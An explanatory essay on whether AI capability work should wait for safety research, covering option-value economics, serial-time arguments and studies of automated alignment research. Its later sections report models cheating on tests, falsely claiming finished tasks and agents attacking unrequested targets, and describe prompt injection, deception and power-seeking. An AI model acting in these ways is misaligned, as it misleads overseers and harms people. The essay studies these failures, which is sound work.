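# Should a dangerous technology wait until its risks are understood, even if others would build it anyway? The sequencing argument in AI safety

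## What does the argument say, and what is the objection to it?

The sequencing argument is the claim that it can be wrong to develop a technology before anyone understands its risks, because whether the technology or the understanding comes first affects how much harm follows. The name is descriptive and has no settled use in the literature. The usual reply, the counterfactual objection, is that others would develop the technology anyway, so one party's restraint achieves nothing or makes things worse. Both arguments have been made about technologies outside computing, but the dispute is now most active over artificial intelligence.

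In AI safety, the sequencing argument concerns two kinds of work. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for example by training larger models or finding ways for a model to carry out longer tasks. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, or shows how likely they are to cause it. Examples include testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon and studying a model's internal computations to work out how it reaches its answers. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Most of the capability research at issue happens at a few frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models about as capable as the best in existence.

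### The argument step by step

1. The technology could do grave and irreversible harm.
2. Research could reduce that harm if it came first.
3. Going ahead now makes it likelier that the technology comes first.
4. So going ahead needs a justification strong enough to outweigh the added risk.

The sequencing argument depends on the possibility of irreversible harm. With most technologies, people learn from accidents and fix the design. But in *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks, which he defined as those whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The sequencing argument doesn't require a risk of extinction, only a risk of harm that nobody could undo, because people would then learn from the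 accident too late to prevent the harm.

The word "could" in the opening premise can be read as covering any catastrophe that a developer can't rule out today. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide using what they know at the time. This reading makes the premise easy to satisfy, arguably too easy, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any new technology. The sensible response is to demand more justification as the probability and size of the harm increase, and to demand little when the fear is remote.

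The premise about research is that it does more good before the technology exists than the same effort would do afterwards. If nobody can study the danger until the technology exists, waiting doesn't help.

The conclusion is that whoever goes ahead bears the burden of proof, not that the technology should never be built. It relies on a moral principle that few people would dispute, that making a grave harm more likely requires a good reason. There may be good reasons, since the technology might cure diseases or avert some other danger. A developer who weighs these against the added risk and finds them sufficient has accepted the argument and provided the justification it requires.

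### Three claims inside one objection

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of present-day AI, left Google in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). According to a blog post about the same interview, *Godfather of AI regrets his life's work, says NYT*, he also thought that developers should not scale AI up further until they have understood whether they can control it. He thus applied the counterfactual objection, which he called an excuse, to his own past work, and the sequencing argument to what other developers should do next.

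His version is the simplest one, that the same thing would have happened without him. But people who say "others will build it anyway" often mean something else, and the phrase covers at least three claims.

A developer who claims that **"my restraint makes no difference"** means that the same harm would occur at about the same time whether or not they took part. If so, going ahead does not make the technology any likelier to arrive before its risks are understood. To support the claim, the developer would need to estimate the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later the capability would exist anywhere in the world if they held back. That could be nothing, a month, or three years. "Somebody else would have done it" does not specify how much later. If a rival would have made the same discovery five years later, the discoverer brought it forward by five years, and whether that matters depends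 on what safety researchers could have done with the time. Even where the claim is true, it only removes one reason for holding back and gives nobody a reason to build.

**The careful-developer argument** is that "it is better that I build it than someone worse." A developer who makes this argument may admit to bringing the technology forward, but offers the justification that the sequencing argument requires, which is that the outcome will be better with a safety-minded company in the lead. An estimate of delay is not enough to test this claim. The evidence has to show that developers behave differently, that the difference changes the harm, and that the careful developer would stay careful with rivals close behind. It also has to show that the careful developer would displace the worse one rather than join the race alongside it.

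The claim that **"restraint makes matters worse"** is that holding back could itself cause harm, even if every developer were equally careful. A pause might prolong people's exposure to another danger that the technology would have reduced. It might also let a trailing country catch up, making the race tighter when it resumes. Assessing this claim requires knowing how rivals and governments would respond to a pause and how large the other dangers are, rather than comparing the companies' safety records.

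These claims are hard to reconcile. If one developer's restraint makes no difference at all, it cannot make matters worse, and it cannot matter which developer builds the technology. The claims can be consistent if the technology would arrive in the same year regardless, but the character of the leading company affects how it arrives. In practice, discussion tends to shift between the two claims. Developers told that they are bringing a danger closer can answer that it would come anyway, and when asked why they should then take part, they can answer that they are more careful than the rest. Either answer may be correct, but evidence for one does little to support the other, so anyone who makes both claims needs evidence for each.

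### Bostrom's proposal to change the order

The idea of influencing the order in which technologies are developed began as an answer to this kind of objection. In the policy section of his 2002 paper, Bostrom conceded much of the objection. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed." The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so no ban would prevent every violation. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be terminal if it involved machines that copy themselves in the wild. A few pages earlier, he had asked whether laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) would bring any safety if some "less scrupulous countries" went ahead regardless.

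He argued that people can affect the rate at which technologies develop, and potentially their sequence. He called the resulting policy differential technological development. Under it, people should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and bring beneficial ones into use sooner, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, defences against nanotechnological weapons should be in place before many independent powers can attack with them, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics should come before biological weapons.

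The timing of a technology can matter even if the technology is inevitable. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg argues this from a strong form of inevitability, Bostrom's later "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg observes that even then, the order in which technologies arrive remains open. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. If he is right, the fact that someone will eventually build a technology does not refute the claim that it would be better to build it later.

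It is unclear how much of Bostrom's concession applies to AI, because he limited it to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly even for those technologies, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Sandberg concludes from past bans that they can work where the infrastructure is large, costly and visible, but tend to fail where the incentives are strong. Frontier AI has both features, since its training runs need enormous computing facilities and the commercial incentives are very strong.

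Bostrom wrote that what "we" can affect depends on how we define "we". A government, or all the leading laboratories together, can change the pace of a whole field, but one developer perhaps cannot. His proposal therefore answers the objection that nobody can stop a technology, but not a single developer's objection that slowing down alone would change nothing.

The part of the paper that now seems strangest is its case for the early development of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct, but he still thought the technology worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without defences against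 them. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

This passage, from the paper that named differential technological development, claims that restraint makes matters worse. Nielsen doubts the claim because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective. He also worries more generally that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield, for instance, may tempt its owner to strike first. The sequencing argument in AI avoids some of this problem because it compares a technology with research into that technology's own risks, whereas Bostrom compared one technology with another. Some of the problem remains because safety research often also makes a model more useful.

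### Two documents from the AI industry

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit, with start-up-like pay for the staff. Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation, and by December the two were co-chairs of the new OpenAI. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

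Within two sentences of the email, Altman moves from inevitability to a preference about who should develop AI first. He gives no reason there to think that a new laboratory would do better than Google, and he does not consider whether a second well-funded contender would speed both up. His question is also whether anyone could *stop* AI, and a person can answer no but still think that a delay of some years is possible and worth having.

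Altman promised in the email to comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation, so it would be unfair to read it as indifferent to risk. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), a hostile party's account, says that Altman had approached him that March about an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI, and quotes a June email in which Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". In a November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. That safeguard would apply once the technology existed, but according to the sequencing argument, one is needed sooner.

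The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the opposite view in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence had to be well justified and to increase with the size of a system's potential effects, which is the sliding burden of proof described above. As a first step, they called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

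The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors" rather than one company stopping alone, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly. A joint pause answers the claim that one developer's restraint makes no difference, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that restraint makes matters worse. The Future of Life Institute addressed this second claim a week later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff replied that nobody "wins" by launching a system that might prove uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, though they offered no measurements to support the point about catching up. They also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. They inferred this from public statements in which the laboratories'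 leaders had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation.

Altman in 2015 and the letter's signatories in 2023 agreed that AI was dangerous enough to need special arrangements. They disagreed about whether the people building it could be brought to wait together, and Musk ended up on both sides of that question. He was among the letter's signatories, according to a Fortune (2023) headline, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails* that Musk told lawyers he had held off until then because he feared the harm AI might do, and that this came to seem "naïve" once he concluded that others would build artificial general intelligence with or without him.

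## Why does it matter whether the technology or the understanding of its risks comes first?

Economists asked this question about forests long before anyone asked it about AI. A planner who clears a forest today gets farmland, but can no longer keep the forest if it turns out next year to be worth more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in certain important cases such uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity.

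### The value of waiting

Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument as a small model. A planner can clear a unit of forest now for a known benefit, B₀. Next year the planner will learn which of two situations is the real one. With probability p, cleared land turns out to bring a net loss, Bₓ, which is a negative number. Otherwise it brings a gain. If the planner could restore the forest, any positive B₀ would be reason enough to clear it today, because the planner could correct a mistake next year. If clearing is permanent, it pays today only when

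B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0

where r is the discount rate, the rate at which later benefits count for less. Since Bₓ is negative, today's benefit has to be large enough to cover the chance of getting stuck with the loss. The possible gain does not appear in the condition, because a planner who waits can still clear the forest next year and collect it. The extra amount that today's benefit must cover, −pBₓ/(1 + r), is the option value of leaving the forest alone.

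The result doesn't require the planner in this model to dislike risk, only that the damage be irreversible and that there be a prospect of learning more. Economists later doubted whether it holds when the planner can clear any amount and benefits don't rise in proportion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely even then, and that the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher is partly defending his own earlier result. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, turned the idea into a rule for investors in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). They should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information they expect to gain by waiting is worth.

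A hypothetical product launch shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the launch produces a gain of 100 if the product is safe and a loss of 800 if it is harmful, counting the effects on everyone, with a 10% chance of harm. The company can launch now or wait one period for research. Gains and losses that come one period later count for 95% as much.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10 |
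| Wait for research that always reveals harm | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 |
| Wait for research that catches half the harmful cases | 0.9 × 95 − 0.05 × 760 = 47.5 |
| Wait for research that reveals nothing | 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 760 = 9.5 |

Launching now has a positive expected value, so a company that compares it only with never launching will go ahead. But launching now is a poor choice compared with waiting. Waiting for perfect research loses 4.5 in delayed gains and avoids an expected loss of 80. Even research that caught only one harmful case in 150 would roughly make up for the delay.

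That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of harm is 1%, launching now is worth 91. Waiting for perfect research is slightly better, at about 94, but waiting for research that detects half the harmful cases is worth only 90.25, so in that case the company should launch now. The 5% discount represents all the losses from waiting, which could be far larger if the product would save lives.

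The bottom row of the table matters most for the sequencing argument. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. Otherwise, the size of the gain is an empirical question, and there are few estimates. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect was considerably smaller than that of ordinary valuation problems, such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world. So the option value can be real but matter less than whether the 100 and the 800 are accurate.

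"Irreversible" is also an imprecise word. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree. If a farmer lets a secondary forest grow where a primary one stood, it may look much the same but have a different ecology. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD notes that governments that wait for better climate science avoid spending money they could never recover, but the warming continues in the meantime and may itself be permanent.

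### Why a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that every sector of an economy could use. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector already using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, since a more capable system does more harm when misused.

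Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a planner should adopt it in a given sector when

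Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the output of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what a stuck sector would lose for good, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ times the new technology's output) exceeds what the new technology still produces.

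Sectors with low potential damage meet this condition early, and the others follow as the probability of disaster falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. In the numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would get stuck with it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

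The better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Its potential damage grows faster too, and when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, a gain that arrives a few years late loses little of its value. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, so in the last term of the condition, a unit of permanent net damage counts about 71 times over at 2.6% growth (1 divided by 0.014) and 500 times over at 3.8%. The result, including the 60-year figure, is therefore sensitive to how close the two rates are.

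The result holds only when the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although some delay is still worthwhile. Even when the damage is large, faster growth can speed up adoption in the early years before slowing it.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with high-damage sectors going before low-damage ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. One remedy they consider is to let low-damage sectors use the technology freely and make the others wait until a set date.

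In this model, the planner chooses how widely people use the technology, which keeps improving at the same rate whether anyone uses it or not. A society that waits therefore loses none of the improvement. The decision whether to develop more capable AI is different, because sales help pay for the next AI model and a pause on capability research would stop some of the improvement. The potential damage would then grow more slowly, but society would give up more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman give a good reason to think that society should spread risky technologies slowly, but the case for building them slowly needs a further argument.

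### When only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans objects to a different assumption, that people learn about harms just by letting time pass. He calls this "lab learning", as if a laboratory could find out whether AI is safe. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who chooses how widely people use AI in the first of two periods, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full adoption). If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in that period equals the level of use, so a regulator who allows no use learns nothing, however long they wait.

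To see why reversibility matters in the launch example, suppose the product brings its gain of 100 or its loss of 800 in each of two periods, with the second counting 95% as much as the first. If the launch is reversible, the company can stop the harm after one period by withdrawing the product, but if it is irreversible, the product stays in use.

| How people learn | Launch | Full launch now | Wait one period | Best choice |
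|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reveals harm | Reversible | 95.5 | 85.5 | Launch now |
| Research reveals harm | Irreversible | 19.5 | 85.5 | Wait |
| Only use reveals harm | Reversible | 95.5 | 9.5 | Launch now |
| Only use reveals harm | Irreversible | 19.5 | 9.5 | Launch at 57% of full scale, worth about 34 |

A reversible launch earns an expected 10 in the first period, and by the second the company knows whether to continue, which is worth another 85.5. Waiting is clearly right only where research reveals the harm and the launch is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman study a case close to this one. If the launch is irreversible and only use reveals the harm, the company should launch partially, because a wider launch is more likely to expose the harm but also makes more of it permanent.

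At a 12% chance of harm, a full launch has an expected loss of 8 in its first period. If research can reveal the harm and the launch is reversible, the company should wait, since waiting is worth 83.6 and launching 75.6. If only use can reveal the harm, launching now is still worth 75.6 but waiting is worth nothing, because a period later the company would still not know whether the technology was harmful and would not launch at those odds. Gans concludes that a regulator who expects a new technology to do more harm than good in the short run may still be right to speed it up, to find out whether it is harmful.

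Whether waiting is right depends on whether people can reverse a decision to go ahead and whether waiting teaches them anything. For AI, both answers vary from case to case. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when a product behaves the same way in use as in the test, as with medicines and building materials, but works badly when people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI, for example, may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over the longer term it may also give them new ways to learn. A trial before release would pick up only the direct effects. Gans's other examples are misinformation and job losses.

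Learning from use works best when the harm is quick and obvious. Nielsen cites the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. He thinks societies learn far less well from harm that is slow, hard to measure or spread thinly over many people. Learning from use also doesn't help with the existential risks for which Bostrom ruled out trial and error. Gans acknowledges this limit and sets catastrophic risk aside as a worry about artificial general intelligence rather than the AI of the time.

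The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause in training more powerful systems, though Gans describes it as a call for a pause on adoption. During a training pause, people could have kept using GPT-4 and regulators could have kept learning from it. Gans's model is a strong objection to keeping existing AI off the market until somebody has proved it safe, but a weaker objection to delaying the next generation, where it applies only to harms that the current generation is too limited to show.

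In his newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be difficult to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause in development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. In his own model, however, a trial at a tenth of full scale exposes the harm only a tenth of the time. Real trials may well do better, because a few thousand users are enough to reveal a common problem. But they would still miss a rare one, and they can't show what happens once nearly everyone uses the technology.

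Moving quickly can also make a technology harder to reverse. Gans worries that by the time harms appear, developers may have taken one AI design so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible, and he recommends public funding for a wider range of designs. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might teach people about misuse and that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile, but they add that early use might also increase the risk. They and Gans disagree mostly about the facts of each kind of harm, and their models are compatible given the same facts.

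### Order, gradualness and time

Finishing research on a technology's risks before it launches improves the *order* of events. Slowing the technology down can also help by making its arrival more *gradual* or by leaving more *time* overall. People who argue for slowing down often mean all three at once, but each requires different measures.

DNA synthesis shows why it matters which comes first. Companies make DNA to their customers' specifications, and they can use software to screen each request against the sequences of known dangerous organisms before filling it. A cheap benchtop printer would let a laboratory make the DNA itself, bypassing the company's check. It would be better if such printers became common only after good screening existed and manufacturers could build it in, whatever year that happens. If the screening will be ready first anyway, delaying the printers another 20 years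 wouldn't change the order. If it won't be, engineers can correct the order by speeding up the screening, without slowing the printers.

Sandberg points out that some technologies have to come in a fixed order because one depends on another. Telescopes, for example, required clear glass. Whether AI safety research similarly requires more capable AI is a large, separate question. When the order isn't fixed, it can have lasting effects, because the technology that arrives first often sets the standards and shapes the regulations for later ones.

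A technology that arrives gradually advances in many small steps instead of a few large jumps. Small steps produce more warnings and give researchers time with the technology while it is not yet very dangerous but already resembles what it will become. With gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, scientists would want to watch a limited release for a long time before trying a larger one. Delay doesn't guarantee gradual progress. If AI developers stopped training for several years while chips kept improving, the first model afterward could be a bigger jump than any that would have happened without the pause.

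More time overall helps with things nobody can schedule, such as laws, social norms and protective ideas that no one has had yet. Scientists who want a broad public discussion before anyone edits the genes of human embryos are asking for this kind of time, rather than waiting for a particular invention. Extra time is less precise than a better order and is worth little if nobody uses it, but it also protects against dangers that people failed to foresee.

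The 2023 letter asked mainly for safety protocols to come before more powerful models. A six-month pause adds very little time, so its value would have depended on whether the laboratories could finish useful protocols before it ended. A government that wanted to give society time to adjust would need a delay of years or decades. One that wanted gradual progress might prefer limiting how much more capable each new model could be, rather than pausing at all.

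### Which technologies are protective?

Putting protective technologies first requires knowing which ones are protective. Nielsen lists several disputed cases besides the missile shield. Some people tell him that brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a computer, are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with very capable AI. But the same devices might let companies or governments influence what people think. Geoengineering is also disputed. Many see deliberate cooling of the planet as a defence against climate change. But in a 2019 paper, Bostrom warned against developing any form that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon, which very many people depend on for food.

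Nielsen takes these objections seriously because funders already pay for work they believe is protective, and could end up making things worse. He accepts that some technologies are clearly protective, such as flame-retardant building materials and improvements to aircraft safety. But those already exist and have familiar uses, whereas Bostrom's proposal was meant to guide investment in technologies whose long-run effects nobody has seen. Nielsen reaches no firm answer, but he suggests looking for a better category and, in the meantime, asking independent people with different outlooks to re-evaluate regularly whether a given line of work is protective.

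The objection is strong against any plan to sort all technology into protective and dangerous kinds decades ahead. It is much weaker against the launch example, where the company only needs to know whether its research can detect harm in its own product and doesn't have to classify the product as offensive or defensive. The DNA case falls in between. Screening is about as clearly protective as a technology can be, but a detailed list of dangerous sequences would also interest an attacker, so the protection depends on who holds the list.

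For AI, the difficulty also arises in safety research. Nielsen is among those who argue that some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, has plausibly brought very powerful AI closer. In the launch example, this would be research that detects some harmful cases but also shortens the time available for detecting them. Whether it helps on balance depends on how much it reveals and how much time it takes away. People can roughly estimate both for a particular project, but not just from its being labeled "safety".

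## Can AI safety research be done before the capabilities exist?

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something about the danger in the meantime, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about AI systems that don't exist yet. Some think the most important work is theoretical, will take decades and has to start early. Others think safety researchers make little progress until they have a capable system to study, so an early pause would achieve little.

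### Work that more people cannot speed up

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gave a toy model of the case for starting safety research early. In it, making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four parts of 25 years each. Four people can work on these parts at the same time, but each part takes at least 25 years however many people join in, because each step depends on the one before. Soares calls this kind of calendar time serial time.

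If AGI is 26 years away, four people who start now will finish the slow parts of the research in 25 years, a year before it arrives. But suppose a large group completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work and, in doing so, advances AI enough to bring AGI forward by two years. Nine-tenths of the research is then complete, but AGI arrives after 24 years, a year before anyone can finish the slow parts. If safety requires all of the research, that AGI will not be safe.

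Soares argued against researchers who justify work that advances both safety and capability by saying that it advances safety more. He thinks they mostly make progress that more people could make in parallel later. In exchange, the field loses time for serial work, where each step depends on the last, and it can't get that time back. He expects theory to be the most serial part. It's hard to imagine anyone producing general relativity without years of rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however much money is available. By contrast, many people can divide up the work of observing how existing models behave.

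Soares also used the model against a plan that some capability researchers favour: build AI until it is almost dangerous, then stop and study it. Supporters expect far more people to be working on safety by then. Soares doubted this, but argued that even if it happened, the researchers would have a few years at most, too few for the serial work. He expected so little time because several laboratories tend to make the same discovery at around the same time, they often publish it or fail to keep it secret, and excited people convince themselves that it's fine to carry on.

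The toy model's conclusion depends on the 25 years falling where it does. If AGI is T years away, the longest chain of dependent steps takes L years and someone brings AGI forward by d years, the loss is decisive only when

T − d < L ≤ T

With L at 25, T at 26 and d at 2, the condition holds. But if the longest chain takes ten years, losing two still leaves plenty of time, and if it takes forty, there was never enough. Nobody knows how long it is, so a fairer version would treat its length as uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 years. Losing two years then lowers the chance of finishing the serial work from 52% to 48%. That is a serious loss, but the parallel work gained in exchange might be worth it. If safety needs both kinds of work and the trade guarantees that the parallel work gets done, the trade helps whenever the parallel work would otherwise have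 less than about a 92% chance of being ready. Soares thinks the parallel work isn't the bottleneck, which would make the trade a bad one, but people who accept his distinction can still disagree with him about this.

A more basic reply is that there may be no 25-year theory to wait for. Engineers often make things safe enough by trial and improvement, with only a partial theory of why their methods work. Safety researchers might do the same with each generation of AI and then use the resulting systems to help with the next, provided their methods stay ahead of capabilities. Theorists who work for decades without experiments may also end up with the wrong concepts. Most of Soares's examples of slow progress come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where steps unusually often have to be done in order, whereas engineers have often sped up under pressure, as in wartime.

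Someone who sides with Soares can answer that engineers make fast progress once they know roughly how a thing could work, and that nobody yet knows this for AI much more capable than people. The reply about engineering is strong if alignment is a set of faults to find and fix, but weak if existing methods stop working beyond some level of capability. Neither side can show from today's models alone which is true.

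### What capable models have taught

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, defends doing safety research alongside capability research. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents (systems that take actions in the world to complete a task) and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

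He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would spend the time on running laboratories more reliably, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and more testing. He therefore wants pacing, or slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Two things changed his mind about the urgency. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

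This view suits Amodei's interests, since his company spent the intervening years building the models, but it could still be correct. Even so, the extra time he asked about could have been used in 2023 for at least one thing, developing the audited safety protocols that the open letter proposed. Writing a protocol or training an auditor doesn't require a very capable model, and Amodei's own plan begins by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. His argument is much stronger for experiments on the models themselves.

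One way to test whether safety research can come before capabilities is to compare what researchers expected with what they later found. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists eight hazards of advanced AI that it calls speculative, including deception, power-seeking, and the gaming of badly specified goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika identified the hazards largely by thinking about incentives. For example, more power is useful for almost any goal, so a developer who trains agents to accomplish many goals gives them a reason to acquire it. That argument doesn't depend on any particular model, but by 2022 researchers already had early language models to learn from, so the list wasn't a pure prediction.

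All three hazards now have benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with a score. Capable models also made it possible to measure how often the behaviour occurs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects some of the developers' own figures. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed a task in 29% of samples. Researchers could not have worked out either figure from theory alone. Other problems, such as prompt injection, would have been hard to study at all without a capable language model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and a model that reads the document obeys it.

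So theorists identified several of the important failures early, and experimenters with capable models found how common they were and what reduced them. This supports Amodei's view that remedies come from working with capable models, but it doesn't show that all useful work has to wait for those models. A researcher who expects deception can start designing tests for it before any model deceives anyone.

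### AI systems as safety researchers

Capable models can also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models. These included deception, power-seeking, prompt injection, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get the model to comply.

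For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It would then train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and submit the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results and build on them. They could not train the target on answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

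The evaluator scored each model on three to five safety benchmarks. On each one it calculated how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one narrow version of the problem. Methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following did not count.

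Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In automated audits, where another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

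Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The gap was large for deception, where the automated method closed 85% of the distance and the human idea closed 20%, according to Anthropic. But the people had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. The comparison mostly shows that trying many ideas with agents is cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and each person received $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

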